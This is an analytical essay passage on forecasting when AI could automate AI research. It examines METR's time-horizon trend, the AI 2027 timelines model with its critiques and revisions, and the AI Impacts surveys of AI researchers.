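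Real work is also messier than a test because it rarely comes with a program that can score it, and it often involves other people, limited resources or mistakes that cannot be undone. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 such features of "messiness". Models did worse on the messier tasks than on equally long tidy ones, but they improved at a similar pace on both. Even the messiest tasks were scored automatically, so this result covers only part of the difference between tests and real work. METR later found that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole.

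METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method beyond software to fields such as self-driving and operating a computer through its screen, using less detailed data. The trends were again roughly exponential, but the horizons differed widely between fields. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

AI companies have released figures on work done in their own laboratories. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete real research tasks without help.

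| Human time for the task | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The author Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, from these data and a similar chart from Google, that METR's trend badly overstates what AI can do. He estimates the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Projections from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively, and he says the gap is widening.

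If OpenAI's task lengths describe its own researchers, their familiarity with the project would explain much of the 33-fold gap, since people who know a project are 5 to 18 times faster. That would leave a factor of about two to seven for messiness and other causes. Naam's comparison also estimates the latest models' horizons from their scores on a capabilities index instead of using METR measurements. The conversion relies on a rule of thumb that five points equal one doubling of the horizon, and any error in that rule changes the size of the gap.

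The claim that the gap is widening is more important, because a constant gap would only delay the date. A logistic curve fitted to OpenAI's figures for the two groups of tasks puts the 50% horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. That is a doubling every five months, well within METR's range. The same curve puts the 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, which is hardly any growth. This calculation is rough, because each curve has only two points and the 80% horizon is far outside the range they cover. It suggests that agents are completing more long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. It also suggests that Kwa and colleagues' finding of equal doubling times for the 50% and 80% horizons may not hold for real work.

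Success rates also depend heavily on the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. A single time horizon for "AI research" averages over these large differences.

### What horizon would amount to automated research

Kwa and colleagues give two reasons for choosing a one-month horizon. The researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI that could do any task better than most experts given a month to do it would surpass people at writing large applications, founding companies and making scientific discoveries. New employees also take roughly a month to start being useful. Neither reason comes from the data. Kwa and colleagues point out that a one-month horizon on software tasks is a weaker achievement than the one Ngo described.

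The forecast date depends heavily on the horizon assumed necessary. If automating research required a horizon of a working year, about 2,000 hours, the trend would have to cover seven doublings from 16 hours instead of 3.4. That would take 20 months at the fastest doubling time and nearly four years at the slowest. Nobody has observed an AI that automates research, so the required horizon can't be measured from an actual case.

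Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care that went into the tasks but considers human time a flawed measure of how hard a problem is. Kwa and colleagues found that human time predicts models' average success well across the whole range, with longer tasks clearly harder. Fithian's flat stretch shows that the relationship can still fail for tasks of similar length. Marcus also says METR's posts about the study left out the paper's careful qualifications. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* criticizes readers for taking the study as confirmation that AGI would arrive within five years. It argues that the results provide little evidence about AGI and, if anything, count against the most aggressive forecasts.

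METR accepts much of this. It says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate jobs, because the tasks suit a newcomer with no context, come mainly from software, and have clear criteria for success. Its more recent work tests research ability more directly. In September, METR (2026) evaluated whether Claude Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up research at Anthropic. The five test tasks included a contest to train a small language model quickly and a set of conceptual arguments to assess. Newsroom America reports that in the November update, METR had models design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. An AI could have a long horizon on tasks with a clear right answer and still lack the judgment to choose what to work on.

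METR has also tried measuring research in money, using a metric called the *expenditure horizon*. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes it as the budget at which an AI and a human researcher achieve the same improvement for the same cost. The AI is cheaper only below that budget. METR tested the metric on a public contest to speed up the training of a small language model, where human contributors spend roughly $2,500 on each 1% gain in speed. Six models, each with up to $10,000 per run, had expenditure horizons between zero and $3,300, and only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made meaningful progress. Because the metric includes the cost of failed ideas, it is closer than a pass rate to what a laboratory needs to know. It covers only one contest so far, and the human cost is very uncertain.

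AI may already be affecting the trend that forecasters extrapolate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that, in another investigation published on 5 November, METR found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance, although human researchers still directed the work. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. The two explanations lead to different forecasts because AI assistance could grow as models improve, whereas spending growth has to slow eventually. Forecasters cannot distinguish between the explanations using the horizon data alone.

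Sarma and colleagues suggest a use for time horizons that does not depend on extrapolation. They include time horizons among the indicators that governments should monitor, and propose that planners reconsider long timelines once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own. Two working weeks is about 80 hours. Of METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, one is far below 80 hours, one is just below, and one is well above.

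## The AI 2027 timelines model and its successor

METR's measurements don't show how the time-horizon trend will change or what time horizon would amount to automated research, and anyone forecasting a date for automated research has to estimate both. The best-known attempt is the forecast behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. The scenario describes month by month how a leading company automates its own research and builds superintelligent AI before the end of 2027. By the group's own count, almost a million people visited the website within weeks.

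### The April 2025 forecast

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimated when an AI company would first have a *superhuman coder*. The forecasting company FutureSearch added its own estimates.

To meet the target, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. A company with 200 research engineers would need 6,000 such agents. People could still decide which experiments to run. Outsiders would need the company's internal records to check whether it had met the target.

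The first of two methods extends METR's trend. It starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes and doubles that horizon until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need. It then adds about four months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts about one month because companies may have better models internally than the public ones METR tested.

The required horizon is mostly a guess. Lifland put it at ten years of human work and Jurkovic at a month and a half. Lifland thought six months would be enough if the tasks were real projects and the horizon were measured by how long top engineers take. He raised his estimate to ten years because METR's tasks are tidier than real work and its testers are slower than the best engineers. His 80% interval ran from one month to 1,200 years.

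A simulation turns these guesses into dates by drawing each input at random, thousands of times, from the range the forecaster considers plausible. The resulting spread of dates does not account for the chance that the forecaster put a range in the wrong place or left something out.

### A curve that reaches infinity

Lifland gave a 45% chance that time horizons would keep doubling at a steady pace, a 45% chance that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before, and a 10% chance that doublings would take longer and longer. Jurkovic's figures were similar.

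The accelerating curve reaches infinity on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 3.6 and the third takes 3.24. Infinitely many doublings take

4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40 months.

The first ten doublings take 26 months and the next ten take nine. All the others fit into the last five months.

Lifland and Jurkovic's median estimate for the first doubling of the time horizon was 4.5 months. Their median curve therefore reaches an infinite horizon 45 months after March 2025, at the end of 2028. The table shows how long the curve takes to reach various horizons, before any adjustment for cost, unreleased models or AI's help with research.

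| Required 80% horizon | Doublings from 15 minutes | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
| 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1,200 years (top of Lifland's range) | 23 | 104 months | 41 months |

Raising the requirement from 10 years to 1,200 years makes the forecast date more than two and a half years later with steady doubling, but only four months later on the accelerating curve. The two forecasters' requirements differ by a factor of about 80, yet their dates on that curve are only eight months apart.

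The 10% figure matters far more. A ten-year horizon would be 51 months away if each doubling took 5% less time than the last, 37 months away at 10%, and 22 months away at 20%. The April version used exactly 10% in every accelerating run.

### Benchmarks and gaps

Lifland put more weight on the second method. It estimates when AI will match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's test of AI research engineering. It then adds the time AI would need to cross seven gaps between that test and the work of an AI company. The table gives each forecaster's median in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

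| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or scores | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

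Lifland and Jurkovic had reasonable data on time horizons and costs, but say they estimated the other gaps much less rigorously. The list still shows where the forecasters disagree. FutureSearch thought AI would need 18 months to learn to work without a test that tells it whether it has succeeded, while Jurkovic thought three months.

To turn these sums into dates, the model adds the time until AI matches the best human on RE-Bench and shortens the wait by assuming that AI speeds up research along the way. Each forecaster also made a final adjustment for factors outside the model, such as politics and the economy.

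| Median (80% interval) | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon extension | 2027 (2025–2039) | 2027 (2025–2033) | none |
| Benchmarks and gaps | 2028 (2025 to after 2050) | 2027 (2025–2044) | 2032 (2026 to after 2050) |
| After adjustment | 2030 (2026 to after 2050) | 2028 (2026–2040) | 2033 (2027 to after 2050) |

None of the final medians is 2027. The scenario used that year because it was one of the most likely years in every version of the model. These distributions have long tails, so their peaks come well before their medians. In *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, Schwarz praised the work of FutureSearch's co-authors but explained why FutureSearch expected a later date than they did.

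### titotal's critique

The most detailed outside review is *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, published in June 2025 by titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name. titotal read the code as well as the text and objected mainly to the model's structure.

The accelerating curve had little support. Lifland and Jurkovic argued that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, especially for language models, which learn from examples and have far more examples of short tasks than of year-long ones. Lifland and Jurkovic also cited the faster doubling since 2024, but many other curves fit that too, and new training methods may have given a one-time boost. Their argument that companies now release models sooner after training them counts against acceleration, because shorter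 delays make recent progress look faster than it was.

The model's accelerating curve also fitted the past badly once it included AI's help with research, as titotal showed by plotting the median curve against METR's data. Applied to past years, the formula for that help implied that AI progress was 66% faster in early 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic himself estimated that AI tools had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster.

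Other problems came from differences between the text and the code. The text describes fitting an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, which predicted that AI would match the best human in 2026. The simulation instead uses date ranges that the forecasters chose themselves, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal at first called this a falsehood, then apologised after finding the ranges in a table, but still thought the text gave the wrong impression. The "exponential" option was also misleading, because it too accelerates once AI starts to help with research.

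A widely shared graph of AI 2027's prediction did not come from the timelines model. Its caption said each doubling was 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%. The original version of the graph left out the two earliest models in METR's data and showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15. Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, posted later versions with new results and presented the match between those results and the prediction as weak evidence for the forecast.

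Finally, titotal drew six curves that could each claim to fit METR's data, given a plausible story about which points to trust.

| Story | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with AI's help | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The 2024–2025 pace continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Acceleration that never reaches infinity | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
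| METR's long-run trend | 2031 | 2035 |
| Progress levels off | never | never |

The first two stories look too fast given the data since then. Jurkovic's threshold is a time horizon of about 250 hours at 80% success. METR's strictest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was 11.3 hours at 50% success, and horizons at 80% are usually four to six times shorter. Even its loosest estimate, more than 270 hours at 50%, does not clearly reach the threshold. Growth has also been well above METR's long-run trend, which counts against the fifth story. The remaining stories reach Jurkovic's threshold in mid-2027, in mid-2029 or never.

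### What the forecasters conceded

Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the graph did not represent the model and withdrew the argument about release delays. They also agreed to explain the exponential option properly and accepted that the second method might be better without RE-Bench.

The AI 2027 team defended setting the ceiling of the RE-Bench curve by hand, which titotal had also criticised. When titotal fitted the ceiling to the data instead, it came out at about 0.5, although METR's own reference solutions score 1.0. The team was right on this point, because the ceiling cannot be lower than a score people have already reached.

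They also stood by the main conclusion. Lifland's updated model still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027, and more than 10% with the built-in acceleration switched off. They argued that a forecast has to include important factors even without data on them. Leaving out AI's help with research, for instance, would mean assuming it has no effect.

The forecasters called the model the least bad one available and argued that publishing it let other people see the reasoning and improve on it. One critic in the discussion replied that the best available model is not necessarily a good one. The critic also suspected that the forecasters had tuned the model's many free parameters until the results matched their intuitions. Lifland said he had tried to avoid this but had probably done it to some extent. He added that the modelling had also changed his and Kokotajlo's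 minds.

titotal's own conclusion was that nobody should make life decisions on the basis of such a model, and that people should look for plans that work across very different futures. That is compatible with finding the model useful for locating disagreements. But readers who took its dates as an extrapolation of data were relying mainly on the forecasters' judgment, and a disclaimer that Lifland and Jurkovic added in December 2025 now says so.

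Critics and the group itself also found errors that changed the forecast dates. Before titotal's post appeared, Lifland had revised the model based on suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. The largest change allowed for *diminishing returns*, where each improvement takes more research than the last. It moved the horizon-extension median by 13 months, and all the changes together moved it from August 2027 to February 2029.

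In December 2025 the forecasters disclosed a bug in the model's code. The model multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by a factor that rises, in their example, from 1.1 at present to 8.5 once there is a superhuman coder. Halfway to that point, the factor should be 1.87, but the code gave 3.06. The bug changed the median forecast by about nine months.

It probably also explains the mismatch with 2022 that titotal had noticed by June 2025. The intended formula never falls below 1, however far back in time it is run, while the formula in the code falls towards zero. The code was public, but the forecasters did not disclose the cause until December 2025.

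### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model replaced both methods in December 2025. It drops the 30-fold requirements from its first milestone, an automated coder, which only has to replace a company's whole coding staff. The model still extends METR's trend to a required horizon, but it ties the trend to effective compute instead of calendar time. Horizons therefore grow more slowly if investment or hiring slows, and faster if AI speeds up research.

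After coding, the model tracks *research taste*, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Better taste matters more as coding becomes cheap, because the company still has a limited number of chips on which to run experiments. Research effort is taste multiplied by the rate at which the company can run experiments, and it improves software according to

growth rate of S = research effort / S^β,

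where S is the efficiency of AI software and β is how quickly improvements get harder to find. Suppose β is 1 and AI permanently doubles research effort. Software then improves twice as fast at first, but once it is twice as efficient, the growth rate is back where it started. In the April 2025 model, the same doubling would have raised the growth rate forever.

This feedback is weaker than in AI 2027. With the median settings, improvements in taste alone don't sustain an accelerating loop, because each doubling of research speed takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations, each doubling takes less time than the one before, which can lead to very rapid progress.

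With Lifland's median settings and accelerating horizon growth, the old horizon-extension model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new model predicts one in December 2031. The AI Futures Project breaks down the five-year difference as follows.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before the superhuman coder | 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |
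| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need compute as well as labour | 1 year |

About seven months of the delay came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than the old median settings had predicted.

The successor model still uses an accelerating curve. The argument is now that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length, so its time horizon should become infinite. Lifland and Jurkovic had doubted this argument in a footnote to the April forecast, because METR measures whether an AI completes a task, not whether it does better than people. If an AI's success rate keeps falling as tasks get longer, its time horizon stays finite even if it outperforms people at every length.

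When Kokotajlo replaced the accelerating curve with steady growth, his forecast for the automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. With the recent doubling time of about four months, steady growth gave 2030. He doubted that he should keep his other settings fixed, because the horizon an automated coder needs may mean something different on a steady curve. He was also nervous about relying so heavily on METR's trend, since he did not know whether AI would need a horizon of one month or 100 years.

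### The forecasts move again

By the time of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's moved by a similar amount, to mid-2030 according to AI Productivity's news item on the update, *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

Lifland's adjusted median went from 2030 to mid-2032 and back to 2030 in about a year, although the first figure was for a different milestone, the superhuman coder. His adjustments also offset much of the model's instability. He had added more than a year to the April model's output because he suspected unknown mistakes, and the model did turn out to contain mistakes. This supports his judgment, but it makes the published median a poor measure of how well the model works.

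The update describes the automated coder milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This description is easy to grasp, but companies are unlikely to face that choice, so people could still disagree about whether the milestone had been reached.

Later in 2026 the group added two other ways to forecast when the automated coder will arrive, one based on AI revenue and the other on *coding uplift*, which is how much AI speeds up programmers. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that the level of uplift corresponding to an automated coder is much less uncertain than the corresponding time horizon. The choice of curve also matters less for uplift.

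The three methods gave similar dates, which the AI Futures Project found surprising and somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had obtained it with different models, but the same group set the inputs for all three methods, and its members chose each method's weight in the combined forecast.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened and concluded that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

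| Quantity | AI 2027 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annual revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The SWE-bench prediction was the clearest miss. The best score was 72% when the group made the prediction, and it rose by less than a fifth of the expected amount. The forecasters judged that most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on pace, including AI agents that impress in demonstrations but often fail in practice. They had expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now estimate that the lead is two months at most.

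Averaging the categories gives an overall figure of 58% to 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but seven of them are about compute, and the group did not want compute to count for so much. The grade for time horizons depends on which curve counts as the prediction. METR's 80% horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph that the group had publicised.

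These grades compare actual progress with the scenario's pace, but none of the forecasters had given 2027 as a final median. If the superhuman coder arrived in 2028, as Jurkovic's median implied, it would take about one and a half to two times as long as in the scenario. A pace of 65% is therefore roughly what he should have expected, and it is faster than Lifland's 2030 forecast implied.

At 65% of the scenario's speed, the rapid progress it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group shifted this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030 because it expects growth in compute and staff to slow. Later in 2026, it raised its estimate of the pace to 70–90% of the scenario's speed. The forecasters graded their own predictions both times, though they published the individual scores.

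In a typical run of the model at AI 2027's pace, the 80% time horizon reaches about three working weeks (120 hours) by the end of 2026. METR's tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long, so the most direct test of the model may be inconclusive.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

AI 2027 scored worst in the grading on its predictions of AI's effect on research. It predicted that AI would make software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Faster research brings every later milestone forward, so an error in this prediction affects the whole forecast.

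In a discussion on Second Thoughts, the forecasters attributed the low score for uplift, 17%, mostly to a starting estimate that was too high, not to slow growth since. The AI Futures Project says it overestimated uplift in early 2025 because METR had not yet published its randomised trial of AI coding tools. In that trial, experienced open-source developers took longer on tasks when they could use the tools of early 2025. The group's estimate for late 2025 was about what it had originally assumed for the start of that year.

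Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools, later asked its technical staff how much AI sped up their coding, and the median answer was a factor of two. A reader of the grading pointed out that METR's trial had shown such impressions to be unreliable, and that the estimates in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%.

Even a correct figure for coding would overstate the effect on AI progress. Lifland and Jurkovic roughly estimate in their April forecast that if AI makes researchers 50% more productive, algorithmic progress might speed up by only 15%, because experiments still have to wait for chips. Algorithms account for about half of AI progress in their model, so overall progress would speed up by about 7.5%.

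Measuring the result directly avoids these guesses. METR's finding that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 suggests a much larger effect. If algorithms account for half of progress and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress would have had to be 2.8 times as fast as before. That would put the feedback ahead of AI 2027's schedule. If faster growth in spending explains much of the acceleration, as some economists argue, the feedback could still be behind schedule.

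Kokotajlo would prefer to extrapolate a trend in coding uplift, measured by high-quality studies repeated every six months. METR's trial gives one point on such a trend, for tools that are now well out of date. Staff surveys are easier to repeat, but a rise in reported uplift could reflect growing enthusiasm as well as growing productivity.

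## Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys ask thousands of AI researchers directly when they expect a milestone to be reached, without using a forecasting model. The best-known series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led four times since 2016.

### The four surveys

Grace's team writes to every author it can reach from leading AI conferences and journals rather than choosing experts itself, as she explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The 2016 and 2022 surveys covered two conferences. In 2023 the team expanded to six venues and wrote to around 20,000 people. It received 2,778 responses and paid respondents about $50 each.

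In the surveys, researchers forecast both high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and full automation of labour, which covers every occupation. The table gives the year in which their combined forecast reaches a 50% probability.

| Answers collected | Results published | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2017 | 2061 | 2136 |
| June to August 2022 | 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
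| October 2023 | January 2024 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | September 2026 | 2042 | 2098 |

The figures in the last row come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey. The survey team invited 19,874 researchers, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them after removing those from people it had invited by mistake.

The forecast date for HLMI moved 19 years closer between the first survey and the last. Without any news about AI, it should have moved slightly later, because each year that passes without HLMI rules out some of the earliest possible dates.

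The 2042 figure was already old when it was published. Between the survey and publication, the longest time horizon on METR's tasks grew from about 40 minutes to at least 16 hours.

### From three answers to one curve

According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities for a milestone. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to one of two versions of the question. In the *fixed-probabilities* version, they estimate how many years it will be until the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 10%, 50% and 90%. In the *fixed-years* version, they estimate the chance that HLMI will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

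The researchers then fit a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. The curve F(t) gives that person's probability that the milestone will have arrived by year t. For n respondents, the combined forecast is the average of the curves:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n.

The headline date is the year in which the researchers' average probability of having high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) reaches 50%. If three researchers give HLMI a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of arriving by 2047, their average is 50%, the same as if all three had said 50%. The headline date therefore doesn't show whether researchers agree.

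Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, re-analysed the 2023 answers and found that more than 15% of the curves fitted to them were extremely poor fits. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it often can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Curves that matched every answer exactly still produced almost the same combined forecast, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

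The method of combining the curves matters more. With averaging, the forecast for full automation of labour doesn't reach 80% until 2843, because respondents who consider it very unlikely keep the average low for centuries. Adamczewski prefers the median probability for each year, although he has very little confidence that this is an improvement. He also combines the answers about tasks and occupations with equal weight. His version gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

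His central date is therefore 26 years later than the published HLMI date from the same survey. Most of the difference comes from including the answers about occupations.

### How the wording changes the date

The raw answers show the effect of wording before anyone fits a curve. These are the median responses in 2023, from Adamczewski's analysis.

| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
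| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | not asked | 10% |

AI Impacts randomly assigned researchers to one of two versions of a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Researchers asked for a date put a 50% chance of HLMI at 20 years, while those asked for a probability gave 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40. Because the assignment was random, the difference comes from how the question was asked rather than from who answered it.

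Fitting and averaging the curves does not remove the gap between the two versions of the question. Grace and colleagues report that the 50% date was 17 years away (roughly 2040) in the fixed-probabilities version and 34 years away (roughly 2057) in the fixed-years version. The published date of 2047 lies between them. The fixed-years version also produced later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

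The difference between forecasts for tasks and occupations is even larger, at more than 50 years in every survey. Respondents also put full automation of labour after HLMI, but it should arrive no later, because occupations are made up of tasks and machines that can do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger thezvi called the 2023 results "full of contradictions".

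The two questions have different lead-ins. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimate automation dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. Thinking of a job that is especially hard to automate could make full automation seem further away. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap.

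In a third approach, they asked researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they began working in it. Extending that pace gave a median of 19 years. This is close to the direct answers about HLMI and far from the 93 years for full automation of labour, but each estimate covers only the researcher's own area of AI.

The probabilities people give can also depend on how a question is presented. AI Impacts describes a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others in which some participants first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Those participants gave probabilities of human extinction nearly a million times lower than people who answered in the usual way. Grace notes that researchers have observed this effect only once.

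The median chance researchers give of machines outperforming people at everything within 20 years ranges from 2% to 50%, depending on the question, which suggests that they have no settled estimate. Many respondents probably work out an answer on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", but still wants one combined figure, because readers otherwise pick the result they like. Of seven academic articles he found that reported either date, six gave only the one for HLMI. A combined figure would prevent readers from choosing between results, but averaging inconsistent answers doesn't show which of them is right.

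### How the narrow forecasts turned out

The surveys also ask about smaller milestones, some of which AI has since reached. The table compares median forecasts from 2016 with the dates of the first convincing public demonstrations. The demonstration dates involve some judgment, especially for the essay.

| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019, when Pluribus beat professionals |
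| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 2025 | 2020, Agent57 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | 2021, Codex |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade | 2026 | 2022–2023, ChatGPT and GPT-4 |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025, DeepSeekMath-V2 |
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | later than forecast |
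| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2022 | later than forecast |

The Putnam forecast was off by 25 years, far more than any other in the table. But the table includes only milestones that AI has already reached, so it favours those reached earlier than forecast. A milestone forecast for 2030, for example, can appear only if AI reached it before then.

Patrick Levermore, a researcher, avoided this problem when he scored the 2016 forecasts in March 2023 by including the milestones that AI had not reached. He judged that AI had met ten milestones, while the forecasts implied about nine. The forecasts' Brier score was 0.21, slightly better than the 0.25 for giving every milestone a 50% chance. Making every predicted wait 1.5 times longer would have worsened the score to 0.26, and shortening every wait by the same factor would have worsened it to 0.29. Up to early 2023, then,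 the forecasts were not consistently too early or too late.

Since then, AI has reached milestones earlier than forecast mainly in language and mathematics, while laundry folding, which needs a robot, came later than forecast. Seven examples can't establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to correct every survey date in the same direction.

Grace and colleagues call a task feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could get AI to do it within a year, whether or not it chooses to. This makes milestones that arrive earlier than forecast easier to detect than those that arrive later, because a working demonstration proves that a task is feasible, while the lack of one may only mean that nobody has tried. For example, perhaps no well-funded laboratory was interested enough in Angry Birds to try it.

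Surprisingly, of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with the 2016 survey, 15 had later forecast dates in 2022 and 2023. Some of these shifts were unavoidable, because a task that is still undone when its forecast date passes needs a new date. The survey method also contributed. The 2023 survey still included a question about when AI would be able to write simple Python code, two years after Codex was released, and the fitted curves can't put a milestone in the past.

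Many more forecasts will soon be testable. In 2023 the respondents gave 33 of 39 tasks at least a 50% chance of becoming feasible within ten years. They expected that by 2028 AI would be able to build a payment-processing website from scratch and write a song that listeners couldn't tell from a hit artist's own work.

### Predictions before the surveys

Earlier evidence about AI predictions came mostly from collections of published forecasts. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala took a database of 257 AI predictions and analysed the 95 that gave a usable date for human-level AI. Many of these predictions put it 15 to 25 years away. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked no different from those of laypeople.

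People still cite Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of predictions about AI by experts and laypeople, but it relied on a misread spreadsheet column. Grace reported in 2016 that the column recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

The database also favours people with something striking to say, because everyone in it chose to publish a prediction. The forecasters meant different things by "human-level AI", and Armstrong and Sotala had to reduce some vague statements to a single date.

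In the AI Impacts surveys, the date by which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 45 years away in 2016, 24 in 2023 and 18 in 2024. This doesn't fit well with the explanation that forecasters simply choose a date close enough to be interesting but too far away to be proved wrong soon. A constant distance of about 20 years would support that explanation.

Another popular suspicion is that people predict the technology will arrive just in time to save them. In 1993 Pattie Maes of MIT listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would be able to copy their minds into computers. The dates tended to match the years the predictors would turn 70. The writer Kevin Kelly later called this the *Maes–Garreau law*, although his evidence was anecdotal. Armstrong and Sotala tested it on their larger collection and found many dates well before and well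 after the predictor's expected death.

### Who answers

About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in 2023, and about 10% in 2024. These rates are normal for a survey of this kind. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys with a median response rate of 26%, but the analysis suggests a rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The results could still be biased, because the researchers who replied may differ from those who didn't.

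Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) summarizes the survey's results in pictures. One reader objected in a comment that researchers who aren't worried about AI may have ignored the survey invitation, and that they would probably have answered differently.

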